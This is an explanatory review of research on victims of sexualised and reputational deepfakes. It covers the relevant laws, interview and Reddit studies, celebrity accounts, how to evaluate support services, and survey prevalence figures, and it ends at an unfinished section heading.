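# Supporting victims of deepfake pornography and reputational deepfake attacks: evidence on harms and on what helps

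## What malicious deepfakes are and what help exists for the people in them

A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with artificial intelligence so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. The word joins "deep learning", a family of AI methods, to "fake". A member of an internet forum coined it in 2017, when it referred to sexual videos of celebrities (Lazard, Capdevila and colleagues, 2025, *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*). Makers can put one person's face on another's body, change the movements of a face, or imitate a voice.

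A sexualised deepfake is a nude or sexual image or video of a real person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. A reputational deepfake is a fabricated image, video or voice recording that shows a real person saying or doing something discrediting but not sexual, such as a councillor accepting a bribe or a shop owner insulting customers. In both cases, the victim is the person depicted without consent.

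Research and legislation focus mostly on sexual deepfakes, partly because they are so common. *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) cites media and cybersecurity reports estimating that 96 to 98 per cent of deepfake videos online are pornographic and that about 99 per cent of the people in them are women. These estimates are based on counts of videos rather than victims. Far less research has examined the people depicted in political and commercial misuse of deepfakes, which UN Women's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Address Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (2026) lists alongside sexual misuse.

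### Sexualised deepfakes as image-based sexual abuse

Researchers class sexualised deepfakes as a form of image-based sexual abuse (IBSA), which is taking, creating or sharing intimate images of someone without consent, or threatening to share them. The most familiar form of IBSA is a former partner posting a private photograph after a break-up, but the term also covers fabricated images. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a multinational study, uses a broader definition that includes sending someone unwanted intimate images and pressuring someone into sharing their own, so published rates of IBSA may count different events.

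Most of what researchers know about image-based sexual abuse (IBSA) comes from people whose authentic images someone took or shared. Anyone advising a deepfake victim has to rely on that work, which is reasonable, though the findings may not fully apply. In interviews with 15 Australian victims of sexualised deepfakes, Flynn and colleagues heard of distress, shame and strained relationships much like those in earlier IBSA research. They also heard of a harm specific to fabrication, the burden of proving fakeness, which is the strain of having to convince others that an image or recording is fabricated. Never posing for intimate photographs offers little protection, because someone can make a deepfake from one ordinary picture.

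The common phrase "deepfake pornography" is disputed. Lazard and colleagues object that "pornography" usually implies consent, and they compare the change from "child pornography" to "child sexual abuse material". They prefer "deepfake gender-based violence", which fits the overall pattern of victims but fits male victims less well. They concede that little is known about these men.

### Creating, sharing and threatening

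Sexualised deepfake abuse can involve four different acts: creating a deepfake, sharing one, threatening to create one, and threatening to share one, whether or not it exists. Someone can create a deepfake and keep it on their phone, share one that somebody else made, or threaten to create one with only an ordinary photo of the victim. These differences affect what a victim can do, because a platform cannot take down a video that nobody has uploaded, and the target of a threat often cannot find out whether there is anything to take down.

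Surveys often combine the creation of deepfakes, their sharing, and threats to do either. Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, counted them separately, using the same 15 interviews as the 2026 paper. Nine victims reported creation, eight sharing, eight a threat to create and seven a threat to share, an average of just over two acts each. The participants came from a recruitment company's database, so these proportions cannot be generalised to all victims. An earlier survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom gave a single figure, 14 per cent, for everyone who had experienced creation, sharing or a threat to share. A "yes" in that survey could mean a video shared around an office, a threat that was never carried out, or an image edited by hand without AI. Lazard and colleagues found similarly combined categories in other research,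 including a survey of 2,676 young Americans that asked about photoshopped images and deepfakes in one item.

Laws differ in which of these acts they criminalise. New South Wales' *Crimes Amendment (Intimate Image and Audio Material) Act 2025* makes all four acts offences and extends them to sexual audio. It took effect on 16 February 2026 under the state's *Commencement Proclamation* (2025). Australia's federal offences had left gaps because they apply only when someone has used the internet to transmit the material, according to *Sexually explicit deepfakes and the criminal law in NSW*. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) addresses publication. The European Union's Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women requires member states to criminalise a narrower set of acts, though they may go further. The table shows the law for adult victims.

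| Act | New South Wales | TAKE IT DOWN Act | EU directive (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating | Offence, up to 3 years in prison | No offence | Offence only if the maker then makes the material accessible to the public |
| Sharing | Offence | Offence if it causes harm or the publisher intends harm; up to 2 years | Offence if the material is accessible to the public and serious harm is likely |
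| Threatening to create | Offence if the aim is to make the victim fear it will happen | No offence | No separate offence |
| Threatening to share | Offence | Offence if the aim is intimidation, coercion, extortion or mental distress; up to 18 months | Offence only if the aim is coercion |

England and Wales have gone furthest in criminalising the creation of intimate deepfakes. Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* to create a purported intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if no image results. Many American states also punish creation, but *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) points out that their laws do not consistently define who in the chain of AI suppliers and users counts as a "creator".

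The wording of these laws affects which victims they cover. The American offence covers a fabricated image only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic one, so a crude fake seems to fall outside it, however humiliating. The European rule on fabricated material refers to "sexually explicit activities" but omits the "intimate parts" included in the rule on other images, so it may not cover a fabricated nude that shows no sexual act. The phrase "accessible to the public" may also exclude common cases, since the perpetrators and victims whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed in 2024 most often described images sent by direct message to the victim, relatives or friends. None of these provisions covers reputational deepfakes, because all of them concern intimate material.

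### Four routes to help in one case

The following case is invented. Ruth, 36, manages projects for a building firm. Her former partner takes a photograph from her social media page, puts her face on a sexual video and uploads it. He then emails the file to her manager, and Ruth hears about it from a colleague.

The story is plausible. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) reports that partners and former partners are the most common perpetrators of IBSA in general. One perpetrator told Flynn and colleagues that he had used workplace chat groups to circulate altered images of an employee he had been involved with. A victim in the same interviews was at work when a stream of messages alerted her that someone had opened an account in her name with fabricated nudes. Her manager had followed the account and thought it was a "side hustle".

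Ruth will probably want the video taken offline first, so she requests a takedown (removal by a platform, host or search engine). The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* gives a platform 48 hours from a valid request to remove the item and requires it to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. One way to find copies is hash matching, which recognises them by a short digital fingerprint without sharing the image itself. The Act's removal duty does not cover email, so the copy in her manager's inbox stays there.

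She may then call a helpline, where a trained worker can listen, discuss her options and refer her to specialists. Full Stop Australia, for instance, runs a free, confidential 24-hour line that offers trauma counselling to people affected by sexual, domestic and family violence.

If she wants her former partner to be punished or to pay compensation, she has to go to the police or the courts. The Council of the EU's directive requires member states to let victims report these offences and submit evidence online. Compensation is less certain in the United States. NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* notes that the 2025 Act gives victims no express right to sue, and that it is unsettled whether the federal right to sue created in 2022 covers fabricated images.

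Some weeks later, Ruth still sleeps badly and dreads meetings. A doctor or psychologist can assess her for anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress and offer treatment. But the danger may not have passed, because the video could reappear at any time. Flynn and colleagues liken this state to continuous traumatic stress, which means fear and vigilance in response to a danger that is still present.

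Victims do not reliably follow this order, and many never take the first step. Disclosure means telling anyone about the abuse, from a friend to the police. A formal report is a disclosure that asks a platform, search engine, safety agency or the police to act. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* reports that victims of IBSA who disclose may tell only people close to them or post anonymously. Data on help-seeking are limited. One deterrent to seeking help is secondary victimisation, the further harm that disbelief, blame or poor handling can cause. UN Women's *When justice fails*, an advocacy piece, lists being believed first among victims' needs.

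The four routes may also fail to convince Ruth's manager that the video is fake, and her livelihood depends on what he thinks. A takedown removes the video without showing him that it was fabricated, a conviction may come years too late to change his mind, and a therapist works only with Ruth. Unless a helpline worker or lawyer helps her approach the firm, she has to prove on her own that the video is fake.

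### How to tell whether help works

Suppose a counselling service measures its clients' distress on a scale from 0 to 80, where higher is worse, and the average falls from 50 to 35 in three months. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, so many would have felt somewhat better without counselling. If the average for similar victims on a waiting list fell from 50 to 38 over the same months, the counselling accounts for about 3 of the 15 points. A comparison group is therefore very important. Ideally, researchers assign victims to the two groups at random, so that the groups start out similar in money, family support and the severity of the abuse. It would be wrong to withhold removal of the deepfakes from half of the victims who ask for it, but researchers can still compare a faster removal procedure with a slower one, or removal alone with removal plus a caseworker.

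The scale should also be validated, meaning that researchers have checked, for example against clinical interviews, that it measures what it is meant to measure, such as depression or post-traumatic stress. Studies should measure functioning as well as symptoms, including whether the victim has kept her job, sees friends and goes online. A satisfaction form can't replace either measure, because a client can be grateful to a kind helpline worker and still be as frightened as before.

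Follow-up over time is particularly important with images because a victim may feel relief when a link is removed, then relapse when a copy appears months later. One woman whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed worried about an employer finding her image in 20 years' time. No study can wait that long, but surveying victims at six and twelve months would catch some of the relapses that a survey at the end of a phone call misses.

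Services seldom publish outcomes, meaning how victims fared afterwards. They tend to publish outputs, meaning what the service did, such as calls answered or links removed. Suppose a removal service finds 100 links to Ruth's video and gets 95 of them taken down. Its output is 95 per cent. Her distress score was 50 before the work began and is still 50 three months later, because five links remain, her manager has seen the file, and she cannot know who saved a copy. On that measure, the outcome is no change. The removals may still have helped, since her score might have climbed to 60 without them, but only a comparison group could settle that. A service might also remove only 40 of 100 links while the victim recovers well because her employer believed her from the start.

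*An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) describes a pilot of an AI agent that collects the facts from a victim of image-based sexual abuse and drafts a formal report. Its developers had experts briefly evaluate it. Experts can judge whether a draft is usable, but it would take a study of victims to find out whether those who use the agent report more often, get a better response from the police or feel any better.

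### The state of the research

The 2025 scoping review by Lazard and colleagues is the broadest overview of social research on sexualised deepfakes. A scoping review describes what a field has studied without grading the quality of each study. The reviewers searched six databases between July and September 2024, using 12 search terms, for work in English from 2017 onwards. Of the 3,148 articles left after removing duplicates, they read 397 in full and kept 64. They excluded computer science and most legal scholarship to focus on psychology and the social sciences.

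Much of the research the reviewers describe is about viewers and makers. It includes experiments on whether people can tell synthetic faces and voices from real ones, questionnaires on how harshly people judge those who make sexualised deepfakes, and analyses of online communities where makers discuss their work. Victims appear less often, and sometimes they are deepfake victims in name only. One three-year project on IBSA in the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Australia included interviews with 75 women, but the published excerpts on manipulated images concern photo editing, not deepfakes. The reviewers do not count studies by method or topic, so the exact share on victims is unknown, but they conclude that "scant research has explored the deepfake victim experience". They mention no evaluation of a removal service, a helpline or a treatment.

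That omission is weaker evidence than it seems, because their two research questions concerned definitions and perpetration rather than support. They also excluded law, which probably removed some work on courts and police, and their search ended before the field's recent growth. Flynn and colleagues believed their first paper from the Australian interviews, published in September 2025, was the first peer-reviewed report of interviews with both perpetrators and victims of this abuse.

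Research from the wider field offers limited help. *Outcomes of image-based sexual abuse among young people* (Hellevik, Haugen and Överlien, 2025) found 12 studies from 2010 to 2024 on how any form of this abuse affects people aged 10 to 24. The nearest equivalent for reputational deepfakes is *Can deepfakes manipulate us*, a scoping review that narrowed 2,004 papers to 22 studies of how deepfakes affect viewers' beliefs, memories and behaviour. The results were often inconclusive, and many of the experiments did not compare deepfakes with ordinary misinformation, such as a false written story. Because the review covers audiences, it can give someone whose voice has been faked some idea of what listeners may believe, but no evidence on how to recover.

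## What victims say in interviews and first-person accounts

Much of what researchers know about life after a sexualised deepfake comes from interviews Flynn and colleagues conducted with 15 Australian victims in June 2024. They also interviewed ten perpetrators. Their 2025 paper covered the forms of abuse and the motives behind it, and their 2026 paper covered the harm. Other studies use Reddit posts and celebrities' public statements, which were not answers to a researcher's questions.

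### The Australian interviews

The recruitment company invited an unknown number of people. Thirty-three replied that they had experienced or committed this kind of abuse, and 25 of them were interviewed and received a small payment. The 15 victims were 11 women and four men, aged 18 to 49. Because the subject was the misuse of images, the researchers offered only audio calls. Where possible, they matched participants with an interviewer of the same gender. The interviews lasted 48 minutes on average.

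The researchers used reflexive thematic analysis, which means they read the transcripts, labelled passages with codes such as "emotional" or "financial" harm, and grouped the codes into broader themes. The method suits a subject that few people have described, because researchers don't have to decide in advance exactly which harms to look for. It does not produce rates, so the 2026 paper gives no figure, for example, for how many of the 15 were afraid at work or had stopped using social media. All the victims it quotes are women, so the harm to the four men is largely unreported.

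Most victims learned of the images from the perpetrator, a relative or a friend. One received an email from a stranger with a link to a website. Victims who were threatened always heard the threat directly from the person making it. Flynn and colleagues (2025) describe four cases that resembled sextortion, in which someone uses sexual images to demand money. One man had kept his clothes on during a video call with a new online contact, who then took a shirtless photograph from his Facebook page and turned it into a nude. He refused to pay, and the image went to at least one of his friends.

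### Harms that resemble those of authentic images

Anxiety is common in the interviews, including those with victims who had only received a threat. After Zara (all names are pseudonyms) turned down a friend's romantic interest, he threatened to make nude images of her and send them to others. She described "really bad anxiety" because he could share such images at any time. Ashanti spoke of feeling inadequate and of strain in her family after she had to involve her parents.

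Shame often came with self-blame. Stella's former partner made sexual images of her as she was leaving him, and she believed he wanted to humiliate her in front of her family. She became depressed and drank "very heavily". She said she did not feel like a victim because she had come to see his behaviour as partly her own. Some victims played down what had happened to them, which the researchers think may have been a way of coping. Victims who describe the abuse as minor may have suffered more than they say.

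Many victims withdrew, online and in person. Kim left social media and group chats and became anxious about being in a room with people. Paige, who had been single for a long time, said she now wondered why a partner would want a photo of her. Stella still shared photographs, but mostly in private messages to people she trusted.

Victims also worried about work. When a prospective employer told Ashanti to expect background checks, she wondered how she would explain such an image to "a person in corporate life". Kim worked with children in a small community and feared that somebody might report her as unsuitable. None of the victims quoted in the 2026 paper describes losing a job or being turned down for one, so the interviews are better evidence of fear about work than of damage to careers.

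Some victims had firmer grounds to fear for their physical safety. Ashanti worried that men who saw the images would think she was sexually available and approach her. After someone set up a fake account in her name, she had watched her existing followers try to join it. Kim received threats that someone would come to her workplace, have her beaten up and kill her mother.

Several victims could not find out who had seen the images. Kim said "the unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out". She could not prove anyone had shared the picture, so she had nothing to ask a platform to remove. Ashanti assumed someone had saved hers in an album.

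Flynn and colleagues class all of these as harms that sexualised deepfakes share with other forms of IBSA. A counsellor who has worked with victims of abuse involving real images will recognise most of what a deepfake victim describes.

### The burden of proving fakeness

Having to prove that an image was fake was a distinct burden, and victims often felt it in advance because they expected not to be believed. Emilia said "no one knew that it was a fake photo" when an altered picture of her circulated by phone among her classmates or colleagues, and she had to sort it out herself. Talia did not know how anyone could establish what was real. Stella dreaded explaining herself to a male police officer and could not see how the police would confirm that the woman in the picture was someone else.

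A victim knows from memory that she never posed for the picture, but everyone else has only the picture and her word, so it is hard for her to prove that it is fake. Finding the original photograph would help, if she recognises it. Otherwise she may have to tell strangers what the image gets wrong about her body, which is a further intrusion. She may also have to convince each new viewer separately, such as her sister and then her employer.

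Perpetrators exploited the chance that other people would believe a fake image was real. Stella's former partner sent her the images, insisted that they showed her, and said no one else would know either way. Zara's friend boasted that he could edit a photograph and tell people she had sent it to him. The researchers describe Stella's experience as gaslighting, a form of manipulation that makes people doubt their own perception. But Stella did not come to believe him, saying "I know that that is not me". Her account is better evidence of isolation, because she was sure the images were fake and expected nobody else to be.

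Proving that a deepfake is fake does not necessarily end the harm. For *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women*, Sultana, Saha and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 women, not all of them victims. Participants said that people judge and shun a woman even when they know the content is fake. One participant, a 23-year-old student whom the researchers call Riya, was active in several voluntary organisations when fellow students circulated sexual images with her face in them. She was pressured to resign from all the organisations, and her mother told her to abandon her degree. Another woman said that sex was so taboo in her family that she would not know how to begin explaining a deepfake to her parents. Evidence of fabrication is of little use to women who cannot raise the subject.

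The American streamer QTCinderella faced a similar problem, although the public knew from the start that the videos were fabricated. In January 2023, a fellow streamer accidentally showed viewers that he had visited a site selling sexualised deepfakes of women he worked with. Strangers then began sending her the images. In Vice's *You Feel So Violated*, she described body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance), the return of an eating disorder, and the same feelings of guilt and dirtiness she had after being sexually assaulted as a child. She said the body in the video was "so convincingly my body, but not my body", and she compared her own unfavourably with it. She also expected to struggle to explain to her 65-year-old father that the videos were not real, and said her family now knew this as her job.

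Having to prove that an image is fake is one of several harms victims face. It is worst when viewers have a reason to believe the image and the victim has something to lose if they do. Flynn and colleagues cite experiments in which people continued to rely on deepfake material after learning that it was fabricated.

### Living with a danger that is still present

The researchers use the idea of continuous traumatic stress to explain the persistent fear. The idea came from work with people exposed to political and collective violence, who might face another attack the next day. For them, staying alert is a reasonable response to a real threat. Post-traumatic stress, by contrast, concerns an event that is over, such as a car crash that a survivor relives in nightmares.

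The threat to a deepfake victim can also be real. Someone who saved the image can post it again, and a perpetrator who still has an ordinary photograph of the victim can make a new one. The second risk is particular to fabrication, because deleting every copy of an authentic image would leave its holder with nothing to share, but the maker of a deepfake could produce another in minutes.

The explanation fits Zara and Kim well, since both were waiting for something that might still happen. It fits Stella's drinking, resentment and self-blame less well. It is also the researchers' interpretation. They did not measure stress with a validated scale, and they interviewed each person only once, so they cannot say whether the vigilance rose and fell with the actual danger. If three people saw an image and deleted it, the victim may remain just as fearful as someone whose former partner is still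 posting. Whether the danger has passed matters for therapy, because treatment designed for a past danger may need to change if the danger continues.

The researchers list continuous traumatic stress among the harms that deepfakes share with image-based sexual abuse (IBSA), because authentic images can also resurface.

### Do the harms go beyond those of authentic images?

Flynn and colleagues conclude that sexualised deepfake abuse causes harms "that extend beyond those commonly associated with IBSA" (image-based sexual abuse). They compared their interviews with published research, but did not interview people whose authentic images had been shared without consent. A theme that appears in their interviews and not in older studies may reflect a difference in the abuse, or only a difference in what the interviewers asked.

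Their list of distinctive features also covers more than distinctive harms. Four of its seven entries concern the ease of making deepfakes, the scale of production, the companies and tools involved, and ways to prevent the abuse. These may explain why there is more abuse, but they do not describe how victims suffer. The other three are closer to victims' experience: a deepfake can be made without a real intimate image or video, it can look convincingly like the victim, and she may feel compelled to show that it is fake.

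The case for a distinct harm is strongest on this last point. A woman whose former partner has posted a real image of her may face disbelief about whether she consented, which can also be exhausting, but she does not have to persuade her manager that the body is not hers. This difference comes from fabrication, which does not require AI. The study included images altered with any digital tool or software, and a skilfully edited photograph would have caused the same problem in 2005. AI has made the problem more common and the images more convincing.

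The interviews do not show whether deepfake victims suffer more than victims whose authentic images were exposed. Being able to say truthfully "that isn't me" might comfort some victims and protect their standing with people who believe them. Others might find a deepfake worse than the exposure of an authentic image, because they had taken no picture and could have done nothing differently. To find out, researchers would need to recruit both groups, match them on who the perpetrator was and how widely the images spread, and ask everyone the same questions. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to say that fabrication adds a task that victims of authentic images do not have, but premature to say which abuse is worse.

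### Accounts on Reddit

For *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, Le and Döring (2026) collected 134 opening posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people usually post under pseudonyms. Each post described a specific case, and most were from 2024. Victims wrote 43 of the posts, perpetrators 30 and bystanders 61. The bystanders included women who had found images on a boyfriend's computer. The perpetrator was a current or former friend or acquaintance of the victim in half of the posts, and a stranger in 28 per cent.

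The researchers then read seven threads closely, only two of which were started by victims. In one, a student wrote that harassers had sent her anonymous messages about fabricated nudes of her, then sent the images to people she knew. She felt afraid and embarrassed, and found the images alarmingly realistic. In the other, a woman had discovered that her partner was secretly making sexualised deepfakes of her. She felt betrayed and could not decide whether to rebuild the relationship or leave. Her post described no sharing, so her distress did not come from what other people might believe.

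Much of the fear in the Australian interviews is about other people seeing the deepfakes. The second thread suggests that even an unshared deepfake can cause serious distress when the victim finds out about it and the maker is someone she lives with or loves.

Another thread concerned a man's cousin, who had repeatedly paid extortionists not to release fabricated sexual videos of him. Some commenters suspected the cousin of blaming AI for recordings he had made himself. They treated his panic as evidence against him, asking why he would have panicked if the videos were fake. He had feared the humiliation of his family seeing them, whether or not they were real. The burden was on him to prove that the videos were fake, even to strangers offering advice.

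An advantage of the Reddit posts is that their writers chose what to mention. However, Le and Döring did not systematically screen out invented posts, and their choice of busy threads may favour dramatic stories. They also used ChatGPT to rephrase the quotations, then edited the results, to protect the writers. The published wording is therefore not reliable evidence for fine distinctions in how victims describe themselves.

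### Accounts by public figures

Celebrities were the first widely known targets of sexualised deepfakes. In *What do you expect?*, Twomey, Foley and colleagues (2025) analysed public statements by eight women and one non-binary person targeted in this way. They used critical discursive psychology, which examines how people present events and assign blame when they speak or write. They also borrowed the term "usee" for someone whom a technology directly targets without their consent or knowledge. The celebrities described distress on finding out about the videos, then obstacles when they sought redress, including people who blamed or silenced them and an industry that profits from the abuse. The journal version, *What do you expect?* (2026), specifies "western celebrities" in its title, which is appropriate given the sample of nine.

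The paper's title quotes a common form of blame, that anyone who appears online should expect this. In 2023, commenters suggested that the streamer Pokimane deserved to appear in deepfakes because she posted selfies. "It makes no difference what you post or what you do", she replied, as Vice reported. A participant in the study by Sultana and colleagues described police in Bangladesh asking why a victim had put her photographs on social media at all. Researchers at University College Cork later found that people who engaged with such imagery tended to believe that public figures were legitimate targets, or that the images did harm only if viewers thought they were real, according to the Irish Examiner's *UCC researchers launch world-first tool to curb harmful AI deepfake abuse*.

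Famous victims also worry about their work and reputation. Sweet Anita, a streamer with a large audience, is quoted in the AI Incident Database, an online collection of reports of harm involving AI. She feared that in 10 or 20 years nobody would know whether she had been a sex worker or the subject of a deepfake. She thought that being taken for a sex worker could lead to a person losing their job and affect their safety. Ashanti, who had an ordinary career, described a very similar fear.

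The interviews, Reddit posts and celebrities' statements all describe how distressing discovery is, how often other people blame victims or make light of the harm, and how victims struggle to regain control. Because these themes appear in all three sources, it is unlikely that they came up in the Australian interviews only because the interviewers prompted them. The Australian victims and Reddit users often knew the perpetrator, while celebrities also had to deal with strangers and with businesses that sold access to the images. Celebrities also have advantages in publicity and legal help, and their public statements may leave out what they would tell a friend.

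### What victims wanted from other people

The Australian interviewers asked victims whether they had told anyone, looked for support or made a formal report. Neither paper reports the answers systematically, so what victims wanted has to be pieced together from passing remarks and other accounts.

Ashanti wanted to know that the image was "completely gone", but recognised that nobody could promise this. QTCinderella wanted the images taken offline, and said in a stream reported by Kotaku Australia that having to pay for this "should not be part of my job". The seller withdrew the videos, but copies were already circulating. She spoke to several lawyers, who saw little else that could be done.

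She also wanted people to tell her before they spoke publicly. The streamer who had visited the site apologised to his audience before he apologised to any of the women, so she was receiving the images before she understood what had happened. She also objected when a political commentator used her distress to argue against all pornography, because for her the problem was consent. Friends and colleagues can tell a victim privately what they have found and let her decide how to speak about it.

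The student on Reddit asked readers to take the emotional harm seriously, block the harassers and accept that she had a right to be online without fear. Most replies contained practical advice, such as going to the police, limiting her own exposure to the images and tightening her privacy settings. The privacy advice may have been sensible, but following it would have made her less visible online when she had just defended her right to be seen there. Some commenters offered sympathy, and others speculated about whether a jealous peer or a former partner was responsible. Most commenters urged the woman whose partner had made the images to leave him or seek legal or professional help, though a few argued that he had done nothing inherently wrong because the two were already intimate.

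None of these studies followed victims to see whether the responses they received helped. At most, the studies identify responses that victims asked for or found hurtful. They can't show, for instance, that being believed early leads to a better recovery.

### What interviews cannot show

Flynn and colleagues report that later interviews mostly added detail to earlier themes, which suggests that their fifteen interviews captured the main kinds of harm among people like their participants. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common each harm is, so a fear that three people describe vividly may be rare or nearly universal among all victims.

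The cause of the harm is equally hard to isolate. Stella's depression and drinking followed both the deepfakes and the end of a relationship with a man she described as controlling. She might have become depressed even if he had never made an image. Her own view of what hurt her deserves weight, particularly when a therapist or friend is deciding how to help, but it cannot show how much harm the images added.

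Researchers also cannot learn from a single interview how distress changes over time. Some public accounts cover a longer period. One woman who spoke to 404 Media was still dealing with the consequences nearly a year after discovering fabricated sexual images of herself, and said there had been times when she did not want to be around any more. Her harasser had kept posting new material throughout that time. Journalists would have less reason to interview a victim whose harasser stopped after a week and who might have recovered by then.

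The largest gap in this evidence concerns people who stay silent. The Australian participants had joined a research panel, recognised their own experience in the study invitation and agreed to discuss it with a stranger. Riya, by contrast, considered legal action but decided against it because she doubted the police could identify the perpetrators and feared publicity and retaliation. Sultana and colleagues reached her, but acknowledge that their sample includes only women with some internet access.

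Some victims do not know that deepfakes of them exist. One perpetrator told Flynn and colleagues that he had assumed the images would never reach the woman in them. In one of the Reddit threads, a woman had found that her partner was making deepfakes of his former partners, acquaintances and a mutual friend, and she was unsure whether to tell them. Until someone tells them, those women will not appear in any interview study, and they may answer "no" when a survey asks whether this has happened to them.

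## Surveys of adults: how common the abuse is, what harm is reported and which actions helped

Anonymous surveys can reach victims who would never volunteer for an interview. The largest representative survey of adults on image-based sexual abuse (IBSA) questioned 16,693 people in ten countries in May and June 2023. Rebecca Umbach, a researcher at Google, ran it with Nicola Henry and Gemma Beard of RMIT University in Melbourne. Their 2025 paper, *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, covers what victims said about harm and seeking help.

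The polling company YouGov recruited at least 1,600 adults in each of ten countries: Belgium, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain, the United States, Mexico, Australia and South Korea. It set quotas for age, gender and region, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct the remaining imbalances. They also weighted the combined results by population, so the United States counts for far more than Denmark. Most earlier surveys relied on convenience samples, such as university students, which are a poor basis for estimating how common the abuse is.

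Overall, 22.6 per cent of respondents said that at least one of five things had happened to them since they turned 18.

| What someone had done | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|
| Threatened to share a nude or sexual image of them | 14.5% |
| Photographed or filmed them nude or in a sexual way without permission | 14.2% |
| Shared a nude or sexual image of them without permission | 12.3% |
| Stolen a nude or sexual image from their device or account | 9.7% |
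| Created a digitally altered nude or sexual image of them without permission | 8.0% |

The overall rate ranged from 13.6 per cent in Poland to 29.8 per cent in Mexico. It was 38.5 per cent among LGBTQ+ respondents and 20.5 per cent among other respondents. About a third of people under 35 reported some form of abuse, compared with 13.5 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Older people have had many more adult years in which to experience it, so their lower rate suggests the abuse has become more common. However, some may have forgotten old incidents or never learned of them.

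### Why one survey produced both 8.0 and 1.2 per cent

Only the last row of the table concerns fabricated images. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a much lower figure from the same respondents, with 1.2 per cent of adults saying that someone had created deepfake pornography of them. Because the 2025 paper lists the 1.2 per cent among the findings of earlier research, a reader might mistake the two papers for separate surveys and conclude that the abuse had grown nearly sevenfold.

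The difference lies in the questions. The 8.0 per cent had answered "yes" when asked whether someone had digitally altered their face or body, without permission, to show them in a nude or sexual way. The alteration did not have to involve AI, so a woman whose colleague pasted her face onto a nude body with photo-editing software in 2005 should have said yes.

The researchers then asked these people whether the material was a video and, if so, whether the video was a deepfake. Respondents could answer "yes", "no" or "don't know", or decline to answer. Only those who said it was a deepfake video counted towards the 1.2 per cent.

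Out of every 1,000 adults, 80 reported an altered image, and of these 80, 12 reported a deepfake video. The other 68 would include people with hand-edited photographs, AI-made still images or videos altered in another way, and people who did not know or did not want to say. Neither paper gives the size of each group.

The 1.2 per cent figure leaves out still images, which is a major omission because sexualised deepfakes of this kind are now very easy to produce. A nude made with AI from a holiday photograph, for example, would not count unless it was part of a video. According to an analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, a single app had generated more than three million "nudified" images by January 2026 (cited in Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Tipping point*).

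Many victims would also have struggled to say whether a video was a deepfake. Only 28.1 per cent of respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography, and someone who receives an anonymous file may be unable to tell how it was made. Umbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated how common the abuse is by leaving out people who were unsure.

Surveys can also overstate how common a rare experience is, because a few mistaken answers have a large effect on a small figure. If one in 200 people with no such experience ticked the wrong boxes, they would add about half a percentage point to a figure near 1 per cent. YouGov removed bots and people who rushed through the questions, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

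The share of adults who knew in mid-2023 that someone had made a sexualised deepfake of them was therefore probably between 1.2 and 8.0 per cent. Neither figure includes victims who never found out. The 2024 paper also counted people who said that someone had shared a deepfake video of them (1.3 per cent) or threatened to (1.2 per cent). In total, 2.2 per cent reported that someone had created, shared or threatened to share a deepfake of them, ranging from 0.7 per cent in Belgium to 3.7 per cent in Australia. The researchers expected these rates to rise as the tools became easier to use, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to rates in late 2026.

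### Why more men than women report fabricated images

Men were more likely than women to say that someone had created an altered sexual image of them (9.4 per cent compared with 6.6 per cent). The gap was proportionally wider for deepfake videos (1.6 per cent compared with 0.7 per cent). Men and women reported covert filming and the sharing of images about equally often.

These results seem to contradict the often-repeated statistic that almost everyone in deepfake pornography is a woman. Umbach and colleagues trace one version of it, an estimate of 96 per cent, to *The State of Deepfakes*, a 2019 report by the company Deeptrace Labs. They describe the figure as the share of online deepfake videos that are sexualised images of women actors and musicians. Flynn and colleagues, however, cite 96 to 98 per cent as the share that is pornographic, and give a separate figure of about 99 per cent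 for women. These descriptions are not equivalent, because a collection of videos could be 96 per cent pornographic whatever the gender of the people in it.

On either reading, the estimate describes videos that were online in 2019, so it is reasonable evidence of what viewers were offered but weak evidence of who the victims were. For example, if a site hosted 1,000 videos, of which 960 showed the same 20 actresses and 40 showed 40 different men, women would appear in 96 per cent of the videos but make up only a third of the victims.

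A count of online videos also misses anything that never reaches a public site. Flynn and colleagues heard mostly about images sent by direct message or in private chats. In sextortion, the image may stay with the extortionist as long as the victim keeps paying. Umbach and colleagues cite research in which men reported sextortion more often than heterosexual women did. The actresses and singers who dominate the public sites, in turn, are unlikely to answer a YouGov questionnaire. The count and the survey may both be accurate, because they cover largely different people.

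The researchers suggest that some of the gap may also arise because women are less likely to learn that they are victims, for instance when men share images of them privately to bond or show off. For deepfake videos, familiarity could also have made men readier to say that a video was a deepfake, since 33 per cent of men knew at least a little about deepfakes, against 23 per cent of women. Familiarity cannot explain the 9.4 and 6.6 per cent figures, because the question behind them did not use the word "deepfake".

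The neutral wording of the questions may also have contributed to the gap. The researchers avoided terms such as "abuse" to include people who did not feel harmed. A man whose teammates had put his head on a stripper's body as a birthday joke could have answered "yes". They did not ask why anyone had made or shared deepfake pornography, so the survey can't show how much of the gap comes from jokes, extortion or women's lack of knowledge.

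Services for victims should expect men to ask for help, especially men facing extortion. But the higher rate among men does not measure how badly the abuse affected them.

### What harm victims reported

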